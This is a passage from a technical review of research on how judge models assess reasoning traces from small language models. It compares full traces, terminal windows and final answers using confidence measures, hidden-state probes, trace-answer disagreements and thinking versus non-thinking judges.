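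An answer that looks settled in the middle of a trace may still change. Lorup stopped each trace once three forced answers in a row agreed, which lowered accuracy on the hard set by 9.2 points. Zhai and colleagues used a cruder rule on DeepSeek-R1, stopping when the last number in two consecutive steps was the same. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often repeats an intermediate result before the final calculation. A window taken from anywhere but the end could therefore give a judge the wrong number to assess.

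### Mathematics compared with multiple choice

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, which suggests that most reasoning comes after the decision. They made Qwen3-4B answer before any reasoning and again after each sentence of it, and the model changed its answer in only 32% of cases.

That average covers four tasks, including one in which the model picks a software tool and almost never changes its choice. The model changed its answer on about four in five math problems.

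| Generator and task | Answer never changes | Mean number of changes | Thinking after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 59% | 3.6 | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 19% | 7.2 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 51% | 4.3 | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 21% | 9.3 | 46% |

Many of these changes are brief, and when Datta and colleagues filter those out, the mean for mathematics drops below two. But in both tasks a large part of the trace follows the last change, so Lorup's result isn't limited to one model or to multiple-choice questions.

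The first column is also the closest match to the control missing from the position test. For about a fifth of the math problems, the model gave the same answer with no reasoning as it did at every later point. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because Datta and colleagues recorded only the most likely next token and would have missed any change after the first token of a longer answer.

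### A wrong trace with a clean ending

Suppose a model has to count the three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 5. The first digit can't be 0, and the correct answer is 15. A wrong trace might go like this.

| Step | What the trace does | Is the step sound? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lets the digits be *a*, *b* and *c*, each from 0 to 9, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 5 | No, *a* must be at least 1 |
| 2 | Notes that no digit can exceed 5, so the upper limit of 9 doesn't matter | Yes |
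| 3 | Counts the solutions as the number of ways to choose 2 things from 7 | Yes, for the equation in step 1 |
| 4 | Calculates 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 | Yes |
| 5 | Decides to check by cases, and finds 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 numbers for the possible first digits | Only if 0 is allowed |
| 6 | Adds 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21, notes that both methods agree, and boxes 21 | Yes, the sum is right |

A terminal window with only step 6 contains a correct sum and two methods that agree. Any competent model could recover the answer, 21, and a judge that didn't solve the problem would have good reason to accept it. But the agreement doesn't support the answer, because both methods rest on the mistake in step 1. If the window also includes step 5, an attentive judge might notice that something is wrong, since there are six cases but only five possible first digits, though the mistake itself is visible only in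 the full trace.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes, meaning everything from the question up to a given step, because later steps inherit an earlier error and it is then unclear what it would mean to call them correct. Once a prefix contains an error, so does every longer one. A terminal window, however, can be free of errors even when the full trace is not. If the first error is at step *f* of *N*, a window of the last *w* steps contains it only if *f* > *N* − *w*. In the example, the first error is at step 1 of 6, so all six prefixes are wrong, and a terminal window has to cover all six steps to contain that error.

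Even a program that checked every calculation in this trace would find no errors. Verification by internal consistency tests whether a trace's arithmetic and dependencies are consistent. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that this method assumes a wrong trace will look wrong somewhere. A judge can see that this trace is wrong only by comparing step 1 with the question.

A judge with the full trace may also blame the wrong step. It might object to the six cases in step 5, where the error first becomes easy to see, and miss its origin in step 1. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) tests a method designed to distinguish an error's origin from the step where it becomes visible, using written solutions to GSM8K problems. Depending on the underlying model, the method located the error in 68% to 81% of the wrong solutions. Even when a solution is short, as GSM8K solutions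 are, having all of it doesn't guarantee that a model will find the first mistake. A judge that only has to accept or reject the answer doesn't need to find it, because an objection to step 5 is enough to reject the answer.

### Traces that leave the right answer

Some traces may contain the right answer early on and a wrong one at the end. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They cut traces from Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models into tenths, returned a growing share of each trace to the model that generated it, and recorded which answer letter the model then assigned the highest probability. On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, 7–11% of answers were right with no reasoning and wrong after the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, a broader set with ten options, 4–5% were.

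Many of these early right answers were probably guesses. With no reasoning, the models answered 31–42% of the GPQA questions correctly, and guessing alone would get 25%. A model that scores 36% could know 15% of the answers and guess another 21% correctly. Losing some of those lucky guesses would account for the whole 7–11%, so the results don't show how often reasoning leads a model away from an answer it had good grounds for. Overall, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points. This gain came from the traces' content about the question, since random text of the same length made little difference and a trace from another question helped little or lowered accuracy.

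Qwen3-8B is a special case because its accuracy rose with more of the trace until the last tenth, then dropped sharply to below that of the smaller Qwen3-4B. Ballon and colleagues traced the drop to formatting. They had asked for a single letter, but the model wrote a \boxed{} expression in 27% of its traces. After such a trace, it gave much of its probability to formatting tokens instead of letters, and among the letters it leaned towards A. The final part of the trace therefore lowered measured accuracy for reasons that had little to do with the reasoning. An experimenter who tests windows at the end of a trace by reading off a single token could run into the same problem and mistakenly conclude that endings are misleading.

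Ballon and colleagues also gave wrong partial traces to other models, mostly stronger ones. When those models had to answer GPQA questions immediately, they repeated the wrong answer 28–51% of the time after seeing a fifth of the trace, and 50–66% of the time after seeing four-fifths. Letting them continue reasoning after four-fifths of the trace lowered the range to 30–57%. Longer wrong traces seem to make other models more likely to repeat the wrong answer, but part of the increase may occur because questions that the first model still gets wrong late in its trace are likely to be harder for the other models too.

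### Confidence at the beginning and the end

The experiments so far compare what different parts of a trace reveal about its answer. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) compared what different parts reveal about whether the answer is right, but they did not use the text.

For each token, they recorded how strongly the generator favored a few candidates for the next token over the rest. The measure comes from *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025). If *P*₁ to *P*₂₀ are the probabilities of the 20 likeliest candidates, then

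confidence = −(log *P*₁ + log *P*₂ + … + log *P*₂₀) / 20.

Confidence is high when one candidate dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities. The logarithms of those probabilities are large negative numbers, which the minus sign makes positive. With only two candidates, for example, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8.

Liu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to write 128 traces for each of 1,200 questions from GSM8K, from MATH and from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They trained a small neural network to predict from the confidence values alone whether a trace's answer was right. To compare positions, they gave it either the first or the last *L* values of each trace, with *L* between 4 and 2,048. On all three benchmarks, the ends generally gave a higher AUROC than beginnings of the same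 length. A sliding window of 64 tokens showed the same tendency, with some irregularities. Liu and colleagues plot the AUROCs but don't print the values, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

At the longest settings, the beginning and end inputs are often identical. In a later experiment with the same generator, 75% of finished GSM8K traces were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so either input would have contained the entire trace. The comparison is more informative at shorter lengths.

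The AUROCs also appear to pool traces from different questions, which can inflate them. Liu and colleagues' voting test avoids this problem because it compares traces of the same question. Weighting each vote by the network's score raised accuracy on 300 MATH questions from 94.7% to 94.9%, a gain of less than one question. The gain was about two questions each on GSM8K and MMLU. Majority voting left little room for improvement on MATH and GSM8K, so these results are weak evidence for or against the score's usefulness.

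In the later experiment, *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) compares only traces of the same problem and accounts for their length. It tests the score used in *Deep Think with Confidence*, which is the lowest average confidence over any 2,048 consecutive tokens, and a detector trained on how quickly the confidence fluctuates. The table gives AUROCs calculated within problems.

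| Score | MATH-500 | MATH-500, length removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter traces rank higher | 0.715 | – | 0.636 | – |
| Lowest average confidence | 0.585 | 0.486 | 0.625 | 0.520 |
| Trained fluctuation detector | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.644 | 0.601 |

Ranking the traces by length works about as well as the confidence scores on GSM8K and better on MATH-500. Once Mallappa removes the effect of length, the lowest average does no better than chance. Length affects the lowest average partly because a longer trace has more places where the average can dip. Only 31 MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong answers, so the figures for that benchmark are rough. Mallappa didn't test Liu and colleagues' network, which may pick up something these scores miss, but Liu and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule out length or difficulty as explanations.

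Ballon and colleagues found a different pattern for another kind of confidence, the probability that a model gives to its chosen answer. Early in the trace, this was 5 to 15 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones on GPQA Diamond, and 10 to 30 points higher on MMLU-Pro. By the end, the gap had nearly vanished for most models because their confidence in wrong answers had become almost as high as in right ones. Both results can hold, since a model may be unsure of individual tokens as it writes and still end up confident in its answer. But Ballon and colleagues' result may be the better guide to how the end of a trace reads to a judge that sees only text.

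Such a judge has no access to token confidence, which isn't part of the transcript. With an open generator, someone could recompute it by running the model over the finished trace. (The generator's hidden states, which are also missing from the text, may favor the end too: the scorer in *HSRM* (2026) worked better on the write-up after the thinking than on the whole output.)

The text contains faint signs of the same signal. Mallappa found that confidence drops sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovers over about 50 tokens. Wrong MATH-500 traces had 6.7 of these words per thousand tokens, and right ones had 5.8. A judge would have trouble using such a small difference, especially in a short window, which might contain one such word or none.

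The length of the full trace is a better clue, but a fixed number of tokens from the end doesn't reveal it. The experimenter could put the token count in the prompt, though how much this would help depends on the generator. Lorup compared pairs of Qwen3.5-9B traces in which one answer was right and the other wrong. On the hard set, the shorter trace was right in 60% of pairs. On a separate development set it was right in 54%, which is within the range of chance.

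## Traces written by instruction-tuned and by thinking models

A generator's training might change which part of its output a judge should read. To test this directly, one could have two versions of the same model, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, solve the same problems, then show one judge several views of each candidate. No one appears to have published that experiment. Among studies of judges that read text, the closest is by Tu and colleagues, who showed the same answers with and without the traces, but all their traces came from thinking models.

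The effect of the generator's training therefore has to be inferred from experiments with other aims. Several of them use the generator's hidden states instead of its text, so their results may not hold for an ordinary judge.

### Probing for correctness

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's hidden states. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the answers a model reaches during its trace are right.

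They divided each trace into chunks, starting a new one where a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the answer in each chunk and compared it with the reference answer. They merged chunks without an answer into a neighboring chunk that had one. They then trained the probe to predict each chunk's label, right or wrong, from the hidden state at the chunk's last token. For example, a trace on the divisor problem that contains the answer 6, then "wait", then the answer 12 supplies one chunk labeled wrong and one labeled right.

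Zhang and colleagues allowed the probe two layers, but a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state was often enough. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a thinking model, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on AIME, but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. The MATH probe was also well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers it rated 80% likely to be right were right. The average gap between its probabilities and the actual rates was 3 percentage points. On AIME, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.76 and the gap grew to 28 points, so someone using it on harder problems would have to set a new threshold.

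For comparison, they trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with the same base model as the thinking model. This model writes one short solution per problem, so they treated the whole response as a single chunk. Its probe did much worse on MATH and was less well calibrated, even when they tested the thinking model's probe only on final answers. They suggest that training on long traces strengthens a model's ability to check itself.

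The comparison has some weaknesses. A long trace contains several answers, so the thinking model's probe probably had more training examples from the same number of problems. The scores also seem to pool answers from different problems, so a probe can score higher by identifying hard problems. The two models also made different mistakes, and the instruction-tuned model's wrong answers may have been harder to detect.

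Zhang and colleagues also tested how early the signal appears by training probes on hidden states from earlier in each chunk. A tenth of the way through the chunk, the probe predicted the coming answer's correctness with about 65% accuracy. Accuracy was 69% halfway through, 74% just before the end and 79% at the answer. Most answers in these traces are right, so 65% may be little better than always predicting "right", but accuracy clearly rises towards the end of the chunk.

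### Scoring the thinking and the write-up separately

*HSRM* measures how well a scorer does with a thinking model's write-up alone and with its whole output. The scorer is a network of about 2 million parameters that reads the generator's hidden states at the end of each step and learns to rank right candidates above wrong ones. The experimenters ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 problems with thinking on and off. With thinking on, they trained one scorer on the whole output and another on only the write-up, which follows the marker that closes the thinking. With thinking off, nothing comes before that marker, so the scorer read the whole worked solution.

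| Generator | What the scorer reads | Correct choice from eight | AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off | Whole solution | 67.1% | 0.631 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | Trace and write-up | 82.0% | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | Write-up only | 83.7% | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | Whole solution | 77.6% | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | Trace and write-up | 86.3% | 0.672 |
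| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | Write-up only | 87.0% | 0.884 |

When the scorer read the full trace, it told right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both modes. It did much better when it read only Qwen3-4B's write-up. *HSRM* attributes this to the wrong hypotheses and doubts in a thinking model's trace, which mean that the hidden state at a given step may reflect a passing idea rather than the final answer. The write-up comes after the model has resolved those doubts.

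The whole output includes the write-up, though, so it contains at least as much information as the write-up alone, and the scorer must have failed to use some of it. One likely reason is that the scorer averages over all steps before giving a score. Zhai and colleagues counted a mean of 70 steps in the MATH-500 traces of a larger Qwen3 thinking model. If the write-up added ten more, it would make up only an eighth of the steps being averaged. The scorer processes the steps before averaging them, so it could learn to give the last ones more weight, but it is small and was trained on few problems.

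The score of 0.884 is also less impressive than it looks. It raised the share of correct choices by less than one point, from 86.3% to 87.0%. Only problems with both right and wrong candidates count towards the AUROC, and there may have been few of them, because the published averages fit a test set of just 100 problems with thinking on. (With thinking off they fit 350, so the rows for the two modes don't compare the same problems.)

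Unfinished traces may also have helped. A selector accuracy of 87% on MATH-500 is low for a thinking model, since Sang and colleagues measured 96.4% for single responses from Qwen3-8B. If many outputs hit a token limit while the model was still thinking, they had no write-up. A scorer that reads only write-ups could then raise its AUROC by learning to rank the empty ones last, without assessing the mathematics.

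### Why a judge may miss what a probe detects

Qwen3-1.7B computes 2,048 numbers in its last layer for every token it writes, but the text contains only the token. Two traces might both end "so there are 12 divisors" even though the model assigned 12 a probability of 0.98 in one and 0.55 in the other. A probe can detect that difference, which isn't visible to a judge that reads the sentence.

As with token confidence, anyone can recompute an open-weight generator's hidden states from the finished trace. But a judge built on another model computes its own hidden states from the same text, and these may not reflect the generator's uncertainty. The probe was also trained on hundreds of labeled examples from this generator, while a judge usually has only a prompt.

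*HSRM* compares a scorer that reads hidden states with one of similar size that reads the text, on GSM8K solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with thinking off. The hidden-state scorer had an AUROC of 0.71, and the text scorer had 0.52, close to chance. But the text scorer started with no knowledge of language or mathematics, so it is a poor stand-in for a judge. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a language model trained to score the steps of written solutions, did better than the hidden-state scorer on the harder benchmarks, with the largest gap on AIME. The text therefore does contain evidence of correctness that a capable model can use.

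*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a probe with a text reader, but at recovering the model's answer rather than judging whether it was right. As DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B worked through multiple-choice questions, the probe predicted the letter the model would choose in the end. The text reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and named the answer the model had committed to, or said that there was none yet.

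On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, and Gemini caught up only later. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, both the probe and Gemini began near chance. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at nearly the same rate, so its text revealed the answer about as fast as its hidden states did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates still differed somewhat.

Model size also mattered. Boppana and colleagues ran the probe on smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using the MMLU questions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model therefore seems to depend more on the reasoning it writes down, and its trace is less likely to be padding around an answer it already had. This is a reason to expect relevant mistakes in the traces of small models, though the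 probe predicted which answer the model would give, not whether that answer was right.

### When the trace and the answer disagree

A judge that sees only the boxed answer has to assume that the answer reflects the trace. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested this assumption by asking the generator a question and then challenging its answer in eight further turns. The challenges included "Are you sure?", a claim to be an expert, and a suggested wrong answer. None contained new evidence.

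For questions the model first answered correctly and later got wrong, they took the trace from the first turn in which the answer changed. They gave it to Qwen3-32B as a separate reader, without the question or the reference answer, and the reader reported which answer the trace reached. The table gives their results when Qwen3-32B was also the generator. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

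| Questions | Thinking | Answer changed to a wrong one | Trace still right when it first changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, four options | On | 12.0% | 34 of 67 (51%) |
| General knowledge, four options | Off | 30.1% | 23 of 179 (13%) |
| MMLU-Pro, up to ten options | On | 17.5% | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| MMLU-Pro, up to ten options | Off | 37.1% | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| General knowledge, no options | On | 25.4% | 55% |
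| GSM8K | On | 4.3% | 8 of 25 (32%) |

In one case the model again worked out in its trace that the answer was C, then wrote D. Li and colleagues conclude that a separate reasoning trace creates such disagreements. Results from two other models fit this conclusion, though they are based on few changed answers. GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons in a separate channel, resembled Qwen3 with thinking on, while Gemma-4-31B, prompted to reason within its answer, resembled Qwen3 with thinking off.

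The effect looks smaller in counts than in percentages. On similar numbers of four-option questions, the trace was right but the answer wrong in 34 cases with thinking on and 23 with it off. The difference was much larger for cases where both were wrong, with 33 when thinking was on and 156 when it was off. Thinking mostly prevented those cases, so right traces with wrong answers make up a larger share of the remaining wrong answers.

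The contrast is also weaker in small models. In an earlier version of the experiment, the trace was still right in 51% of first changes with thinking on and 37% with it off for Qwen3-1.7B. The corresponding figures were 69% and 36% for Qwen3-4B, and 66% and 40% for Qwen3-8B. The 13% figure is for the 32-billion-parameter model and doesn't describe instruction-tuned models in general.

The labels seem fairly reliable, even though they come from Qwen3-32B reading its own traces. GPT-4o read 100 of the traces labelled as having stayed right and found the same answer in 86, no clear answer in 13 and a different answer in one. But both models saw at most 6,000 characters of each trace, so they could have missed a change of answer in the part that was cut.

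Li and colleagues also checked which option letter the model favored immediately after the trace. In 84% of the disagreements, that letter was correct, so the model usually went wrong while writing its response. In those cases, a judge that reads only the response would see an argument for the wrong answer and no sign that the trace had reached a different one.

Whether this matters depends on the judge's task. If the task is to say whether the final answer is right, a judge that sees only the answer is at no disadvantage, because that answer is wrong and the judge should reject it. A judge with the full trace could do worse if it finds the right answer there and accepts the response. The trace is useful when someone wants to know what went wrong or hopes to recover the right answer.

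When the trace and the answer disagreed, Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match the trace. On the four-option questions, this corrected the answer in 13% of cases and made a right answer wrong in 56%. They attribute this to wrong suggestions from earlier turns, which the trace repeats and the new answer can pick up. But those 56% of answers were right before the rewrite, so the trace was probably wrong in many of the disagreements, and a judge that notices a disagreement still has to work out which one to believe.

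Such cases were rarer on GSM8K. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the answer to a word problem is the number the last calculation produces, so the trace can't easily reach one number while the answer gives another. An option letter can more easily differ from the trace's conclusion, but that can't fully explain the gap, since the rate stayed at 55% when they removed the options and asked for short written answers. The GSM8K rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 52% from only 25 changed answers. There was no GSM8K run with thinking off.

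For judging math solutions, the number of cases is more useful than the rate. Across eight challenges to each of nearly 600 correct GSM8K answers, there were eight cases in which the model's first change of answer contradicted its own trace. An ordinary candidate solution faces no challenges, so the boxed answer to an arithmetic problem probably almost always reflects its trace. Mismatches could be more common on longer problems, where the model may reach several answers before choosing one.

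### Which steps change the answer

If a full trace helps a judge, it should be because the judge can find the steps that matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured which steps those are. They cut a response after every step, had the generator finish it 50 times from each cut, and counted how often it reached the original final answer. A step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the change in that rate:

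advantage = (rate with the step included) − (rate just before it).

In one geometry solution, a step that raised a possible mistake in the coordinates of point A increased the rate from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. An earlier, similarly worded step about a possible mistake in the problem setup had an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are 95% sure that it shifts the rate by more than 10 percentage points.

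Such steps are rare, making up 1.8% of all steps in Qwen3-1.7B's responses with thinking off and a smaller share with thinking on. Du and colleagues asked several Qwen models to rate every step's importance from the text. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, beat chance, but its score was one ninth of the highest score possible given the measurement noise.

Training helped mainly with wrong responses. When trained models selected 0.5% of steps as the most important, 55–60% of their selections in wrong responses were consequential, close to the maximum possible given the noise. In correct responses, only 8–16% were, although 72% was possible. These responses were written with thinking off, but the same difference between correct and wrong responses appeared with thinking on.

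This is fairly encouraging, because a judge's main job is to catch wrong answers. But some of the success may come from an easy clue, since the step most often consequential in wrong responses was the one stating the final answer, which a model can find without understanding the mathematics.

The models also went wrong in different ways with thinking on and off. In the next table, the thinking-off figures cover Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, while the thinking-on figures cover only the smallest of these. Du and colleagues call the path to an answer sudden if a single step produces at least half of the rise in that answer's rate.

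| How wrong responses reached their answer | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Likely from the first step | 1–3% | 12% |
| Suddenly | 48–56% | 24% |
| Gradually | 39–46% | 59% |

With thinking off, a single step made the wrong answer likely in about half of the wrong responses, and a judge could in principle point to that step. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often invents an answer at the end. A judge, in that case, would need to see enough of the earlier work to notice that the answer doesn't follow from it. With thinking on, most wrong answers became likely over many steps, so there may be no single passage that would make a judge reject them. The thinking figures exclude responses of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, and wrong answers are probably overrepresented among those.

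A step's advantage is also different from its value as evidence. Suppose a model leaves out the zero exponents in the divisor problem on nearly every attempt. Before it writes the faulty step, it is almost certain to end with 6, so the step's advantage is close to zero, even though it is the mistake a judge needs to find. Conversely, a harmless choice of method can have a large advantage. The experiment therefore shows that judges are bad at identifying which steps influenced the generator's answer, but they may not need to know that to check the mathematics.

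For the same reason, the thinking may still contribute to the answer even though the share of consequential steps in thinking traces is low. Du and colleagues found that with thinking on, 61% of responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, compared with 24% with it off, and they describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But the 50 continuations from the first step include all the later thinking, so a high rate at that point may only mean that the model usually reaches the right answer, whichever steps it takes.

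### Whether a reader can follow the reasoning to the answer

Outcome rewards depend only on whether the final answer is right, so training with them doesn't require the reasoning to make sense to anyone else. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tests whether the reasoning of models trained this way still makes sense to others.

The experimenters deleted every occurrence of the final answer from each trace and asked GPT-4o-mini to derive the answer from the rest, once with the question and once without. If both attempts gave the same answer, the reasoning counted as sufficient. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, on each of 40 puzzle and math tasks with outcome rewards, and measured sufficiency before and after training.

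Sufficiency fell on 17 of the tasks and rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On geometry, the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and intersections that a reader could check. On a matrix puzzle, it got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. A model trained to answer immediately did about as well on tasks like the matrix puzzle, which suggests that the reasoning had become unnecessary.

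Training on a small number of example traces raised sufficiency on eight tasks where it was almost zero. The experimenters first trained the model to imitate traces from the stronger o3-mini, then applied outcome rewards. Sufficiency ended at about 65% with 64 example traces and about 75% with 512, compared with under 10% with outcome rewards alone. Rewarding the model for sufficient reasoning during training also raised sufficiency, with no loss of accuracy.

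The small Qwen3 thinking models from April 2025 learned from larger models' outputs, so they may be closer to the models that saw example traces. That is a guess, because no one ran this test on them. The test is harsher than a judge's situation in one respect, because a trace can fail for never repeating the matrix it works on, which a judge can look up in the question. It is more lenient in another, because GPT-4o-mini only has to reach the same answer twice, and a flawed argument can lead it there.

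### Where the evidence seems to lie

One explanation for the results with hidden states is that evidence of whether an answer is right is concentrated near the end of a thinking model's output, where the model restates and checks its answer, but is spread over every step of an instruction-tuned model's short worked solution. If so, a judge could do well with only the end of a thinking model's output but would need the whole of an instruction-tuned model's solution.

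The part about thinking models has some direct support. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next. In Qwen3-0.6B, a thinking model, it moved more in correct responses than in wrong ones, and the difference was concentrated near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference was small and fairly even throughout. A score based on these movements also separated Qwen3-4B's correct MATH-500 responses from its wrong ones among responses of similar length, so the score measures something besides length.

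The two models differ in family and size as well as in training, so the contrast may have other causes. Furuya and Tanimura partly address this by examining more models. The difference between right and wrong responses was largest in thinking models. It was weak and inconsistent in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics but isn't a thinking model, so specializing in mathematics is evidently not enough to produce the difference.

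Together with the *HSRM* scores for write-ups, this makes it fairly well established that the hidden states of small Qwen3 thinking models distinguish right from wrong answers best near the end of the output. One possible reason is that the models restate and check their answers there, and in the position test the endings revealed the answer almost every time. But Lorup found that Qwen3.5-9B keeps checking wrong answers as well as right ones, so the checks may look alike to a judge that reads only the text.

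One study supports the idea that evidence is spread evenly through short worked solutions. In *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models more and more of another model's correct trace and recorded when they could first finish the problem correctly. The useful information is spread out if those points are scattered widely over the traces, and comes in a burst if they bunch together. Of the 12 models that wrote traces, two instruction-tuned Gemma-3 models had the most even spread, while Qwen3-4B ranked ninth and Qwen3-8B tenth.

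The ranking doesn't fully separate instruction-tuned models from thinking models, however, since the thinking models Magistral-Small and GPT-OSS-120B came third and fourth. Roytburg and colleagues used only correct traces, so they measured how a solution helps a weaker solver, and errors may be distributed differently. Also, a small model that can solve an easy problem unaided succeeds from the very start of the trace, so the information looks concentrated there whatever the trace contains.

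Two other results count against the idea. With thinking off, *HSRM*'s scorer did almost as well on GSM8K from the last hidden state alone (AUROC 0.69) as from the hidden states of every step (0.71). But the last state can carry information from earlier steps, which a text judge that sees only the last line would not have, so the evidence may still have been spread over the solution. Du and colleagues also found that about half of the wrong answers written with thinking off arrived suddenly.

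An older and simpler explanation is that much of the difference may come from the length of the text rather than the kind of model that wrote it. A short solution has fewer places where an error could occur, and a judge can read all of it with little computation, so the location of the evidence hardly matters. Location matters much more in a long trace, because the judge may overlook an error even when the text it is given contains it.

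Trace length doesn't closely follow the "instruct" and "thinking" labels, though. According to the newsletter The Kaitchup, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 responds to AIME-like problems with thousands of tokens of hesitation and self-questioning, much as a thinking model does. On GSM8K, the instruct model would write short solutions and the thinking model from the same July release would write longer traces. On AIME, both would write wandering traces, and only the thinking model would add a clean write-up at the end.

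## Instruction-tuned and thinking models as judges

A judge can write its own reasoning after reading the candidate. An experimenter can vary the amount of this reasoning independently of how much of the candidate's trace the judge reads. For example, a judge might read an 18,000-token trace and reply with one word, or read only a boxed answer and then think for 18,000 tokens.

How much a judge reasons depends on its training and on its token budget, the most text it may write. An instruction-tuned judge can give an immediate verdict or write a short assessment first. A thinking judge normally writes a long reasoning trace. Many experiments change the training and the amount of writing together, so it is hard to tell which caused a difference in results.

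### How thinking can replace the candidate's trace

A judge that solves the problem itself needs to see only the candidate's boxed answer, and thinking makes small models much better at solving problems. Qwen3-4B solves 20.2% of AIME 2025 problems with thinking off and 68.3% with it on. If it never made the same mistake as the candidate, the formula for a judge that solves the problem and compares answers would give an AUROC of 0.60 with thinking off and 0.84 with it on. In practice both values would be lower, because judges share some of the generator's errors. The judge sees the same boxed answer in both cases, so the whole difference would come from its own thinking.

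This suggests that a thinking judge should need the candidate's trace less than a judge that has to answer at once. Tu and colleagues found that traces easily misled judges that could reply with only one word. The experiments below vary how the judge reasons and keep the candidates the same, so they measure how much thinking helps but not how much of the trace it can replace.

### One small model, thinking on and off

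In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had three small Qwen3 models pick the better of two responses. The pairs came from RewardBench, which has two chat categories, one safety category and one reasoning category. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers measured computation in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations the model performs.

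For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking raised average accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7% and took 1.82 times the computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead of thinking raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took more than eight times the computation, because the judge had to read the examples every time.

The reasoning category, which combines mathematics and programming, is the closest match to judging math. In the third column, the judge works without thinking but is given an answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

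| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking off, with Sonnet's answer | Thinking on | Computation, on versus off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.5% | 50.1% | 70.3% | 4.3 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8% | 74.4% | 86.9% | 2.9 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.1% | 85.7% | 96.1% | 2.5 times |

Thinking added 19 to 21 points at every size, about twice the average gain across categories. It lifted even the smallest model well above chance. But that model still scored 46.6% on the harder chat pairs and 48.1% on safety, both below the 50% expected from guessing. On 14% of the reasoning pairs, it didn't give its verdict in the required format. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a judge has to reach a certain size before it is reliable, whether or not it thinks.

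About half of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain on reasoning pairs with thinking on seems to come from its verdicts depending less on the order of the two answers. In a sample of the pairs, it gave the same verdict in both orders 76.4% of the time with thinking off and 96.4% with it on. When the verdict changes with the order, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it loses half the credit for that pair. These losses lower accuracy by about 12 percentage points with thinking off and 2 with it on, which accounts for 10 of the 19 points gained.

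A newer model of the same size shows a similar gain. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, in which one response is correct and the other isn't. Some of the questions are not mathematical. With thinking off, the model could write only a verdict and a probability, and it chose correctly 65.6% of the time. With up to 4,000 tokens, it reached 84.0%, about the same as the much larger GPT-5.6 without reasoning (84.4%).

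With thinking on, Qwen3.5-4B's median judgment used 3,319 thinking tokens and took 117 seconds on a laptop. Kev-4B, a decision model built on the same base model, took 0.70 seconds. It returns a probability for each option in a single pass and writes no text. It scored 66.6%, about the same as Qwen3.5-4B without thinking, so its lower accuracy has more to do with the lack of reasoning than with model size.

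In 63% of the JudgeBench cases, Qwen3.5-4B was still thinking when its budget ran out, so a program ended the trace and forced a verdict. These forced verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the verdicts the model reached on its own. Even unfinished reasoning evidently helped the judge a great deal.

### Judging one solution at a time

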